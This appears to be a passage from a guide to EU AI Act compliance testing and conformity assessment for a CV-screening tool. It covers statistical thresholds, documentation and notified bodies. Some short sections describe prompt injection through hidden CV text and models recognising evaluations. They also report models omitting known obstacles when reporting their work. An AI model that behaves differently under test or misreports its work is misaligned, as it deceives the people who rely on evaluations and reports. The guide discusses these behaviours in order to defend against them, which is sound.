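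| Result | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected | 16 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Unqualified applicants interviewed | 160 of 800 | 280 of 800 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.4% | 71.2% |

The strict cut-off looks much better on accuracy. The lenient one saves 8 qualified people from rejection but requires 120 extra interviews, so it is the better choice if a wrongful rejection is at least 15 times as bad as a wasted interview. Management has to make that judgement, and the test plan should record it. Separate thresholds for each type of error are usually clearer than one combined threshold.

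Other laws and contracts can help set test thresholds. Banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements already have to validate them, and can reuse some of the validation measures for credit scoring. A contract may promise customers a certain error rate. EU equality law matters for any tool that selects people, but it sets no numerical limit.

Every threshold also needs a unit. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same risk can look small per interaction and large per year. If a tool wrongly discards 1 application in 10,000 and handles 20,000 a year, the chance of at least one error in a year is about 86%. A provider could correctly describe this as a 0.01% risk or an 86% risk. The plan should give both the rate per decision and the expected number of people affected each year.

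*Governance-as-Code* (2026) offers a formula for robustness that turns these choices into something an auditor can check:

threshold = the larger of *floor* and (*claimed level* − *tolerated drop*)

The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation. The floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark or, later, a harmonised standard. A provider that claims 97%, tolerates a drop of 2 points and accepts a floor of 94% gets a threshold of 95%. If it tolerated a drop of 5 points, the threshold would be the 94% floor.

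The provider writes the claim and chooses the permitted drop, so a modest claim produces an easy test. Only the floor prevents this, and for most high-risk uses nobody has published a suitable floor. The formula is still useful because it requires the provider to give a written reason for each input, which a reviewer can challenge.

### Confidence bounds

A test covers only a sample of cases, so a system that fails in 1% of trials could have a lower or higher true failure rate. The upper confidence bound is the highest true rate that is reasonably compatible with the result. At 95% confidence, a system whose true rate was at the bound would do this well or better only 5% of the time.

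A sound rule is that a metric passes when its confidence bound clears the threshold, using the upper bound for a failure rate and the lower bound for accuracy. The observed rate alone is not adequate evidence, because a system that has completed a single trial without failing has an observed failure rate of 0%. However, the Act does not define "probabilistic threshold" or require any particular level of confidence, so a provider could argue that the observed rate is enough.

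The simplest case is a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. So 300 trials without a failure support the claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. Thirty such trials, a common number for a demonstration to management, support only the claim that it is below 10%.

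A test that allows no failures needs fewer trials but rejects many good systems. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore chooses a test size that limits both the risk of accepting a system that is too unreliable and the risk of rejecting one that is reliable enough. The table shows the trade-off for a 1% failure limit. In every row, a system at the limit has at most about a 5% chance of passing.

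| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 475 | 1 | 31% | 92% |
| 630 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 775 | 3 | 46% | 99% |
| 1,950 | 12 | 81% | Over 99% |

A company needs nearly 2,000 trials if it expects its system to be only twice as good as the limit, but 475 if it expects the system to be ten times as good. A company with several metrics should choose even larger tests, because a good system with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all.

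A point estimate below a threshold can be misleading when the sample is too small. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives an example in which an estimated risk score of 0.18 is acceptable because the organisation's limit is 0.25. If that score were a failure rate from 50 trials, its upper bound would be about 0.29, and the system would fail. The risk register for the CV tool has the same problem. It lists a remaining risk of 2% as acceptable against a limit of 3%, but if the figure came from 4 failures among 200 applicants, the upper bound is about 4.5%. At the same failure rate, the provider would need roughly 850 applicants to bring the upper bound below 3%.

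These calculations assume that the trials are independent and that the test cases resemble real ones. Providers often include extra difficult cases, which makes the overall failure rate higher in testing than in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* corrects for this by weighting each class of case by how often the provider expects it in operation. For example, a tool might fail on 2% of ordinary CVs and 10% of unusual ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 6%, but if only one real CV in ten is unusual, the expected rate is 2.8%. The provider should still report the 10%, because applicants with unusual CVs will face that rate.

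### Comparing two groups of applicants

Estimating a ratio between groups takes a larger sample than most people expect. Suppose a provider runs its CV-ranking tool on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and the tool shortlists 30% of the first and 26% of the second. The ratio is 0.26 / 0.30, or about 0.87, and the provider has set a minimum of 0.80.

The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the result, is

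√[(1 − 0.30) / (1,000 × 0.30) + (1 − 0.26) / (1,000 × 0.26)] ≈ 0.072.

For a one-sided bound at 95% confidence, the provider multiplies this by 1.645, which gives 0.118. The lower bound is then 0.87 × *e*^(−0.118), or about 0.77. The tool fails because its lower bound is below the 0.80 threshold, even though the observed ratio of 0.87 is above it.

With about 2,190 applicants per group, a tool with the same selection rates would pass. But observed rates vary from one test to the next, so a tool whose true rates were 30% and 26% would pass a test of that size only about half the time. The provider would need about 5,000 applicants per group for an 80% chance of passing.

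Whether the tool passes depends on the confidence level as well as the sample. At 80% confidence instead of 95%, the lower bound in the original test is about 0.82 and the tool passes. The Act does not rule out the weaker level, but a provider that switched to it after seeing the result would have no credible threshold.

The 0.80 threshold is a US rule of thumb, not EU law. It comes from 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection, under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counted as evidence of adverse impact. EU law prohibits an apparently neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it. A tool can therefore be unlawful with a ratio of 0.85 or lawful with a ratio of 0.75. A provider may use 0.80 as an internal warning threshold, but should not present meeting it as proof of compliance to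 a customer.

Failing this test means that the evidence is too weak to rule out a ratio below 0.80, which does not prove that the tool discriminates. A provider with few applicants can pool data from several customers or test pairs of CVs that differ in one feature. Pairs are more efficient because the rest of the CV stays constant. Suppose that changing the name on 1,000 CVs makes 30 applicants lose their place and 10 others gain one. The net loss is 2%, with a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, compared with more than 3 points for two separate groups of 1,000. However, pairs detect only the effect of the feature that changed.

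The gate needs a rule for results that are neither a clear pass nor a clear fail. If the observed value misses the threshold, the release stops. If the observed value passes but its confidence bound does not, the provider can collect more data, but it must set the amount and the number of attempts in the plan. A provider that keeps drawing new samples until one passes will eventually release a bad system. With five independent attempts at 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit has a 23% chance of passing at least once. Until the high-risk rules apply, a company could also make a conditional release, in which recruiters read every application and the ranking has no effect on who they reject. After December 2027, an unclear result on an Annex III system should block the release, because the provider would otherwise have to sign a declaration of conformity unsupported by its evidence.

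The test plan for one metric can be short because Article 9(8) requires only the metric and the threshold. Any other entries are company policy.

| Entry | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Metric and unit | Share of qualified applicants below the cut-off, per applicant; expected number of people per year |
| Threshold | At most 2 percentage points worse than recruiters alone |
| Reason | Current error rate, and management's view of a wrongful rejection |
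| Confidence | 95%, one-sided |
| Test cases | 1,000 qualified applicants, with the number from each country and age group |
| Unclear result | One further sample of 1,000, analysed together with the first at a stricter confidence level |
| Sign-off | A named person outside the development team, before the first run |

### Language models and agents

Many CV tools now use a language model, whose outputs can vary between runs on the same input. Repeating a test measures this variation, but repeated runs aren't independent trials. Running 30 CVs ten times each gives 300 results from only 30 applicants. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent trials as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*], where *n* is the total number of results, *m* is the number of runs per CV and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 results are equivalent to about 55 independent trials,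 and the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures is roughly 5%, not 1%. It is better to test more CVs than to repeat the same ones, except in a smaller test of whether the same applicant sometimes falls on different sides of the cut-off.

Small changes to a prompt, the written instruction given to the model, can also change the results. Developers normally try many versions and keep the best. If 20 prompts are all exactly at the failure limit and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. The provider should therefore choose the prompt using one set of data and test it on another. If customers can edit the prompt, the provider should test several realistic versions and pass the tool only if the worst result meets the threshold.

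Thousands of free-text answers are too many for people to mark, so developers often use a second model as a grader. If the grader catches only 80% of failures, 300 clean results support a failure rate below 1.25%, and the provider needs 375 to support one below 1%. To measure the grader's error rate, people have to mark a sample of the same answers without seeing the grader's verdicts. That sample must contain enough real failures, because when failures are rare, a grader that passes everything can still agree with people 99% of the time.

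If an agent completes each step correctly 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will finish a 20-step task without error only about 82% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole task, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time. Some errors are harmless because the agent notices and corrects them, but others, such as wrongly sending a rejection letter, cannot be undone. The provider should test complete tasks and set a much stricter error limit for irreversible actions.

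Applicants can also attack a language model through the text it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, someone could add white text on a white background telling the model to rank their CV first. Testers can submit each CV with and without hidden instructions and compare the rankings. The 3/*n* rule helps little here, because 300 failed attacks show only that attacks of the same kind rarely work. Once someone finds a phrase that works, others can copy it. A single attack that moves an applicant across the cut-off should therefore block the release if testers can reproduce it.

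### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use, which is no longer safe to assume for the strongest language models. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when researchers were testing it. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the report found more signs of this awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

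Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and so treats similar alignment scores from one model to the next as a sign that alignment has worsened. OpenAI had already added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 30 of 300 clean trials are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 10%. In practice, nobody knows what share of trials a model recognises as tests, since its output may not show this.

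These findings concern alignment tests and are weak evidence that a model would rank CVs differently when it detects signs of a test. The risk is greater for agents that can send messages or change records. Still, the provider of any system built on such a model can take some inexpensive precautions. Testers can use real applications with consent, send them through the normal interface, and remove obvious clues such as invented company names. They can also ask people to sort a mixture of test cases and real ones, because a model can probably tell them apart if people can do so easily.

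The two GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported on their work. A tester should therefore check what an agent did rather than accept its statement that it finished the task. If the task was to invite 50 applicants to interview, the tester should check that the outgoing mail contains 50 invitations.

### Benchmarks that map tests to the Act

Several research groups have tried to connect public tests to the Act's requirements. The best-known early attempt is COMPL-AI, which ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released in 2024. According to *VERA* (2026), it derives 18 technical requirements from the Act and links 12 of them to public benchmarks. It also provides a public leaderboard and software to run the tests. Its developers say it is not official auditing software, and it is not one of the Act's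 harmonised standards.

*VERA* presents a newer tool, a dashboard for assessing language-model deployments in light of the Act. The paper distinguishes measuring a model from interpreting the results, and argues that researchers have concentrated on measurement. Popular suites such as HELM, which tests models in fixed scenarios, and Garak, which looks for ways around a model's safeguards, do not report results against the Act's requirements, so the company has to work out how the results relate to those requirements.

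*AIReg-Bench* (2025) tests how well language models can judge compliance from documents. Its developers used a model to write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems, and legal experts marked which articles each system violated. A company that wants an AI assistant to review its technical files could use the benchmark to compare assistants, but the scores don't measure whether the company's own CV tool works.

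For recruitment, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) is closer to a gate checklist. It turns Article 15 into questions, such as which kinds of failure the provider has tested, how the system detects them while running, who is accountable for repair-time targets, and whether the provider has looked for EU-approved benchmarks. The questions contain no thresholds, but a provider needs to be able to answer them before it chooses any.

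Public benchmarks are most useful before development, when a company is comparing models. A model that performs badly on a general test of bias or resistance to attack is a poor choice for a recruitment tool. A good result is weaker evidence, because the Act's requirements apply to the complete system in its intended use, and the benchmark's questions may have been in the model's training data. A company can record benchmark scores at the release gate as background, but whether the system passes should depend on tests with its own prompts, data and users. How far a company can rely on a supplier's results belongs with the checks on bought systems.

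### Faults, attacks and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15(4) requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and suggests backups or fail-safe plans. A provider can test this by causing such faults. For the CV tool, testers could cut the connection to the model halfway through a batch, upload a damaged file or submit a CV in an unsupported language. In each case, the tool should report the problem and send the application to a person. If it gives the applicant a score of zero instead, the provider should stop the release.

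Systems that keep learning after release need another test, because biased outputs can become training data for later versions. The provider can simulate several rounds in which the tool learns from its own shortlists and check whether the gap between groups widens.

Article 15(5) requires technical cybersecurity measures to include protection, "where appropriate", against attacks specific to AI: corrupting the training data or a ready-made component, designing inputs that cause mistakes, and extracting confidential information. For each attack, a provider should record either a test or a reason why the attack does not apply. The attack using manipulated inputs always applies to a tool that reads CVs from strangers.

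The Omnibus added a second way to meet the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act. Under the new Article 42(3) in the adopted text, a high-risk system counts as meeting the requirement if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, and fulfils the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The product and the manufacturer's handling of vulnerabilities must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 of the AI Act requires.

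This saves a manufacturer from proving the same thing twice, but under the last condition it must still address attacks specific to AI. A certificate that covers passwords and software updates but not manipulated CVs would be a poor basis for the declaration. The route doesn't cover accuracy or robustness, and it isn't available to systems outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which may include a CV tool that customers use only as a web service.

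The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the Annex III rules. The first European standard to support the Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. A provider that plans to use this route should keep its own Article 15 security tests ready in case the standards it needs arrive late.

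### Testing in real-world conditions

Tests on past applications cannot show how recruiters will react to a new tool, so a provider may want to try it on live vacancies. Article 9(7) allows this under the conditions in Article 60. Under the definition of real-world testing, a trial that meets all of these conditions does not count as placing the tool on the market or putting it into service. A pilot that does not meet them all may therefore count as a release, and from December 2027 the provider would need to have met every high-risk requirement before starting the pilot.

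Future of Life Institute's *Article 60* sets out the conditions. For the CV tool, the main ones are:

1. The provider submits a testing plan to the market surveillance authority and gets its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the approval is automatic unless national law rules this out.
2. The provider registers the trial, and is established in the EU or has a legal representative there.
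3. The trial lasts at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.
4. Employers that take part receive instructions and sign an agreement on who is responsible for what.
5. Applicants give informed consent, and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage.
6. Qualified people oversee the trial, and they can reverse or disregard everything the tool produces.

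The provider must report serious incidents during the trial and either fix the cause or suspend or end the trial. It is also liable for any damage. Article 61, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires the consent form to explain how applicants can ask for the tool's output to be reversed, and applicants must receive a dated copy. Police tests may proceed without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

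These protections limit what a provider can learn from a trial. People who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. For instance, applicants who expect unfair treatment may be more likely to refuse. The provider should compare the two groups as far as the data allow. The time limit also restricts the sample size. If an employer receives 200 qualified applicants with career breaks each year, a six-month trial covers about 100 of them, and even a trial with no errors supports only a claim that the error rate is below 3%. To reach 300 applicants, the provider needs three such employers, or two and an extension of the trial.

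Live trials are better for studying how recruiters use a tool than for measuring rare errors, which the provider can estimate more precisely from past applications. The plan submitted to the authority should state which thresholds the trial will test and which it will not.

The Omnibus extended Article 60's rules on real-world testing to products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to allow such testing for vehicles, machinery and other Section B products. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* gives 2 August 2026 as the date the extended rules start to apply.

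For an Annex III system, testing under Article 60 offers little legal advantage before December 2027, because a company can still release the system without meeting the high-risk requirements. A recruitment firm that runs a pilot under Article 60 in early 2027 would face stricter conditions than if it put the tool into service. The firm could still adopt the most important conditions voluntarily, especially consent and the power to reverse a decision, because applicants in a pilot face the same risk of missing out on a job whenever the requirements take effect.

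## High-risk systems: technical file, quality system and conformity assessment

To release a high-risk system, a provider needs good test results, a technical file containing its evidence, instructions for customers, a documented quality management system and a completed conformity assessment. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in the EU database. These steps are voluntary until the high-risk rules start to apply.

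### The technical file

*Article 11* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to draw up the technical file before release and keep it up to date. The file must demonstrate that the system complies. A test result with its threshold, sample and date is evidence of this, but a statement such as "we tested the tool for bias" is not, because it only describes an activity.

The minimum contents come from the European Commission's *Annex IV*. The Act does not allocate the work, so the right-hand column is a suggestion.

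| Part of the file | Contents | Team |
|---|---|---|
| General description | Intended purpose, version, links to other software and hardware, forms of supply, user interface, instructions | Product management |
| Design and development | Methods, ready-made models and tools, design choices and trade-offs, what the system optimises for, architecture, computing resources | Engineering |
| Data | Origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of datasets | Data |
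| Human oversight | The measures needed, and how deployers can interpret the output | Interface design and risk |
| Testing | Procedures, test data, metrics and why they suit the system, logs, and reports that the responsible people have dated and signed | Testing |
| Performance and limits | Expected accuracy overall and for particular groups; foreseeable unintended outcomes | Testing and risk |
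| Cybersecurity | Protective measures | Security |
| Risk management | The process under Article 9 | Risk |
| Changes | Changes the provider has planned for after release, and those it has already made | Engineering |
| Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or a detailed description of the alternative | Compliance |
| Declaration of conformity | A copy | Legal |
| Monitoring after release | The monitoring system and plan | Customer support |

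The design entry covers the reasons for design choices, which are hard to reconstruct later. If management picked the lenient cut-off for the CV tool to avoid wrongful rejections, someone should record that reason at the time. The standards entry will be long for any provider that finishes its file now, since the EU has not yet cited a standard for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

The technical file must contain a copy of the declaration of conformity, but the provider can sign the declaration only after examining the file. In practice, the provider can freeze the rest of the file, carry out the assessment, sign the declaration, and then add the copy.

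At the deployment gate, someone outside the project can pick ten figures from the technical file and trace each to a signed report on the version due for release. If the file describes version 3.2 of the CV tool but the bias test used version 3.1, the provider holds the release until it repeats the test or explains in writing why the change could not affect the result.

Small and medium-sized companies and small mid-caps may give the Annex IV information in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must create. Companies that choose this option must use the form, and notified bodies must accept it. The underlying requirements still apply, so a start-up still needs the test results. Makers of products under Section A of Annex I write a single file that covers both the AI Act and the product law. Companies preparing their first file can find worked examples in the *Technical documentation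 guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, but should check it against the amended Act.

### Instructions for use

Providers must give deployers part of this evidence. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear to deployers. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested and that deployers can expect, along with anything known or foreseeable that could change those levels. The example below uses invented results.

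| Information | Example for the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and its metric | The tool put 11% of 1,000 qualified applicants below the cut-off; the true rate could be as high as about 13% |
| Conditions that affect accuracy | Scanned CVs, and school qualifications from outside Germany |
| Results for particular groups | Applicants over 55: 15% of 80; the true rate could be as high as about 23% |
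| Risks, including from misuse | If recruiters reject everyone below the cut-off unread, the share of qualified people who lose their place over a career break rises from 2% to 5% |
| Human oversight | A recruiter reads every application just below the cut-off without seeing its score |
| Upkeep | Computing resources, expected lifetime, and how often the provider updates the tool |
| Logs | How the employer collects, stores and reads them |

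Article 13 doesn't require sample sizes or confidence bounds. They are worth including because a customer would otherwise give the figure from 80 people the same weight as the one from 1,000.

Providers have to include results for particular groups in the instructions only "when appropriate". A provider could use this phrase to leave out an embarrassing result, but Annex IV requires the technical file to cover accuracy for the groups on whom deployers will use the system. An authority that reads both documents will notice the omission, and it is hard to defend the instructions as complete if they leave out a known weakness. For a tool that affects people's jobs, a known difference between groups nearly always belongs in the instructions.

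Whoever checks the instructions should compare every number with the test reports. Marketing staff often edit these documents late and can easily change "rejects 11% of qualified applicants" to "89% accurate", which is a different claim.

### The quality management system

Unlike the technical file, which covers one AI system, the quality management system covers how the company works. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists 13 elements that the provider must document in policies, procedures and instructions. They include design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after release, incident reporting, record keeping and communication with authorities. The provider also needs a strategy for complying with the Act and managing changes to the system, and an accountability framework that sets out what managers and staff are responsible for.

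Article 17 requires procedures for examining and testing an AI system before, during and after development, so a deployment gate with recorded decisions can be part of the quality system. For each element, the approver should look for a written procedure and a recent record of someone following it. A short drill is useful evidence for the incident procedure, because an untested one can fail on something as simple as an out-of-date telephone number.

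The quality system must be proportionate to the size of the organisation, but even a small provider must be rigorous enough to comply. Under the amended Article 63 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, small and medium-sized companies may simplify certain elements, which the Commission must specify in guidelines. Companies with partner or linked enterprises, such as many subsidiaries, cannot use this option. Small mid-caps cannot use it either, although they can use the simplified form for the technical file.

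Companies in regulated sectors can build on their existing compliance work. A medical device maker may add the 13 elements to its quality system. A bank that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law has already met most of Article 17, but it must still meet the requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and serious incidents.

### EN 18286 and the state of the standards

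EN 18286:2026 is the first European standard for the Act's high-risk rules. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) describes the standard as requirements and guidance for establishing, running and continually improving a provider's quality system. The law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the October 2025 draft turned Article 17 into controls on governance, documentation and evidence that a company can implement and audit. That draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), does not require a company to build a separate quality system for AI, and it has an annex on choosing technical specifications and combining the standard with others.

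Following the standard may not give providers a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which makes it valuable. Article 40(1), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, limits the presumption for high-risk systems to "the requirements set out in Section 2" of Chapter III, which are Articles 8 to 15. The only standard cited so far for high-risk systems covers Article 17, which is in Section 3, so on a strict reading the presumption does not apply.

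That reading would make the citation almost pointless, and other provisions count against it. Article 17(4) requires banks to take Article 40 standards into account in their quality systems. A passage that the Omnibus added to Article 40 also refers to a presumption of conformity with the obligations in Sections 2 and 3. Authorities are therefore likely to accept that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, though a court could disagree. A provider can protect itself with a table that matches each element of Article 17 to a clause of the standard and to its own records.

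On either reading, EN 18286 gives no presumption for the requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight or accuracy.

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems. It applies to any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI, and lets the organisation set its own objectives and choose its own controls. The draft European standard, EN 18286, is for providers under the Act, whose objectives come from the law. An ISO certificate gives no presumption of conformity, and it doesn't show that a company can carry out the Act's conformity assessment or report a serious incident to the right authority on time. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that maps its clauses to ISO/IEC 42001, which a certified company can use to look for gaps.

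The standards on risk management, data, logging and human oversight are unfinished, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, was still a draft in July. The German technology association VDE says a standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, is also in development.

### Choosing the conformity assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out which assessment a system needs, and the Omnibus changes the part on products. A provider can identify the right assessment in four steps.

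1. **Does a product law in Section A of Annex I cover the system?** If so, the provider follows that law's procedure, even if Annex III also lists the use. The assessment must include the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and the provider's quality system. Article 43 does not apply to products in Section B, such as cars and machinery.
2. **If not, does the use fall under points 2 to 8 of Annex III?** These points cover everything on the list except biometrics, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. The provider assesses the system itself, a procedure that the Act calls internal control.
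3. **If the system is biometric, has the provider fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications?** If it has, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. If they don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. Where the EU has cited a standard with a restriction, the provider needs outside assessment for the restricted part.
4. **If a notified body is necessary, which one?** A provider can normally choose any that is designated for its type of system. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use, a market surveillance authority does the job instead. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body that the Commission appoints.

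At present, every biometric provider would need a notified body, because there are no cited standards for Articles 8 to 15. For the same reason, manufacturers of high-risk products cannot yet use the self-assessment option that some product laws offer.

### What each assessment involves

SpringLex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* sets out the three checks that make up internal control. The provider verifies that its quality system complies with Article 17. It examines the technical file to decide whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its monitoring after release match the file.

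This last check is the easiest to skip. An assessor can do it by tracing a few decisions through the provider's records. For the CV tool, the technical file describes removing the feature that counted months since the last job, so the assessor looks for the decision in the project's notes, the change in the code and the test that followed. Annex VI does not require a written report, but without one the provider has little proof that the assessment took place.

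For assessment by a notified body, the European Commission's *Annex VII* requires the provider to submit its quality system and technical file, and to declare that it has not made the same application to another body. The declaration prevents a provider from applying to several bodies at once and keeping the most favourable answer.

The notified body can have full access to the training, validation and test data if necessary. It can demand more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

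If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which may carry conditions. If the body refuses, it must give detailed reasons. A refusal over training data is the most expensive kind because the provider has to retrain the system before applying again, so it is worth asking the body about the data early. After certification, the body audits the quality system periodically, and the provider must tell it about planned changes that could affect compliance or the intended purpose.

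### Declaration, CE marking, registration and records

After a successful assessment, the provider draws up the EU declaration of conformity. Article 47 of the AI Act requires a written, machine-readable declaration for each high-risk system, signed physically or electronically. If other EU laws also require a declaration, one document covers them all.

The provider issues the Annex V declaration under its sole responsibility and names in it the standards it applied and any notified body. If the system processes personal data, the provider must also declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. An unresolved data protection problem therefore blocks the declaration, even if the system has passed all its AI tests.

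The CE marking shows customers and authorities that the provider has declared conformity. A system supplied digitally carries a digital marking, which must be easily accessible through the interface or a machine-readable code. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number goes next to the marking. Article 16 also requires the provider to put its name and contact address on the system or, where that is impossible, on the packaging or documentation. The system must also meet EU accessibility rules, so a recruiter who uses a screen reader should be able to operate the CV tool.

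For most Annex III uses, Article 49 then requires the provider to register itself and the system in the EU database before release. Police, migration and border systems go in a non-public section, and critical infrastructure systems go in national registers. Systems that are high-risk only under Annex I are exempt. A public entry includes the declaration and the electronic instructions for use, so journalists, competitors and rejected applicants will be able to read the accuracy figures.

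Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical file, the quality system documents, the declaration and any decisions from a notified body for ten years after release. A company that releases its CV tool in December 2027 must be able to produce them in December 2037. Keeping the model and test code as well is sensible, since a report is hard to defend if nobody can repeat the test. Someone should be responsible for the archive and try to retrieve a file from it once a year.

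### How many assessors there are, and what assessment costs

The number of notified bodies under the AI Act in early December 2026 is probably very small or zero, though there appears to be no official count. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, warned that designation could begin only after further EU and national legal measures, perhaps in early 2027. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are late in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies.

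There is no reliable figure for how long an assessment takes either, and Annex VII sets no deadline for the notified body's decision. If designation begins in early 2027, biometric providers will have less than a year to find a designated body and obtain a certificate. They should contact likely bodies now and ask when they expect to accept applications.

It should also ask what each body will be able to assess. The Omnibus created codes for the types of system and technology that a designation covers. A camera system that identifies people needs a body with the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for images and video. A body designated only for emotion recognition could not assess it.

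The Omnibus temporarily allows notified bodies that already assess medical devices, toys and other Section A products to assess the AI in them too, provided that authorities have already checked their independence and competence under the product law. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to recital 18, this power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the Annex I rules start. But Article 43 sets a deadline only for the application, so the better reading is that a body that applies in time can continue. A device maker should still ask its notified body for proof that it has applied.

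Cost estimates are old and differ widely. When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, a total of €9,000 to €14,500, or 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study that the think tank CEPS led for the Commission that year estimated compliance costs at €29,277 per system.

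The Commission's estimate looks low for a system that needs serious testing. One round of oversight tests with a comparison group takes about 100 hours of staff time, which costs about €5,000 at €50 an hour, excluding the work of testing the data and writing the technical file.

The quality system adds more to the total cost. The CEPS study estimated that setting up a completely new one costs €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,400 a year. For a company with ten high-risk systems, set-up would cost €19,300 to €33,000 per system, while a start-up with one product would bear the whole amount. All these figures predate the final Act, EN 18286 and the simplified rules for smaller firms, so a company will get a better estimate from costing its own first system.

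### The argument over self-assessment

Critics object that internal control lets companies assess their own compliance. Nobody outside the company has to review a CV tool's tests or technical file before release, and the provider earns nothing from the tool until it decides that the tool complies.

The main objection to requiring outside assessment is that there are too few assessors. If every Annex III system needed a certificate on 2 December 2027, and the first notified bodies had been at work for only a few months, good systems would be delayed along with bad ones. This is a strong argument for self-assessment in 2027 but a weak one for keeping it permanently, because few firms will train people to audit recruitment tools as long as the law doesn't require those audits.

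Outside assessment has conflicts of interest too, since the provider usually chooses and pays the notified body. An assessor who relies on documents and announced visits is also more likely to catch an honest provider's mistakes than deliberate fraud. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland, for example, certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone until authorities stopped it in 2010.

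Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend all or part of the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control works, it will need evidence from market surveillance authorities, which will depend largely on how many technical files they request. If they request few, careless providers run little risk, which would support the critics' case.

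A company can reduce the conflict of interest on its own by giving the assessment to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch. For a system that affects jobs or benefits, it can also hire an outside tester, whose report would be the only opinion in the file from someone with no stake in the release. The report would not be a certificate under the Act, because Article 43(2) prescribes internal control for these systems, and the provider would remain fully responsible.

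### Blocking criteria

A system that fails any criterion below should not be released. The criteria with a legal basis become binding on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

| Criterion | Evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The technical file is complete and describes this version | Every part of Annex IV, or a reason why it does not apply; signed and dated test reports | Article 11, Annex IV |
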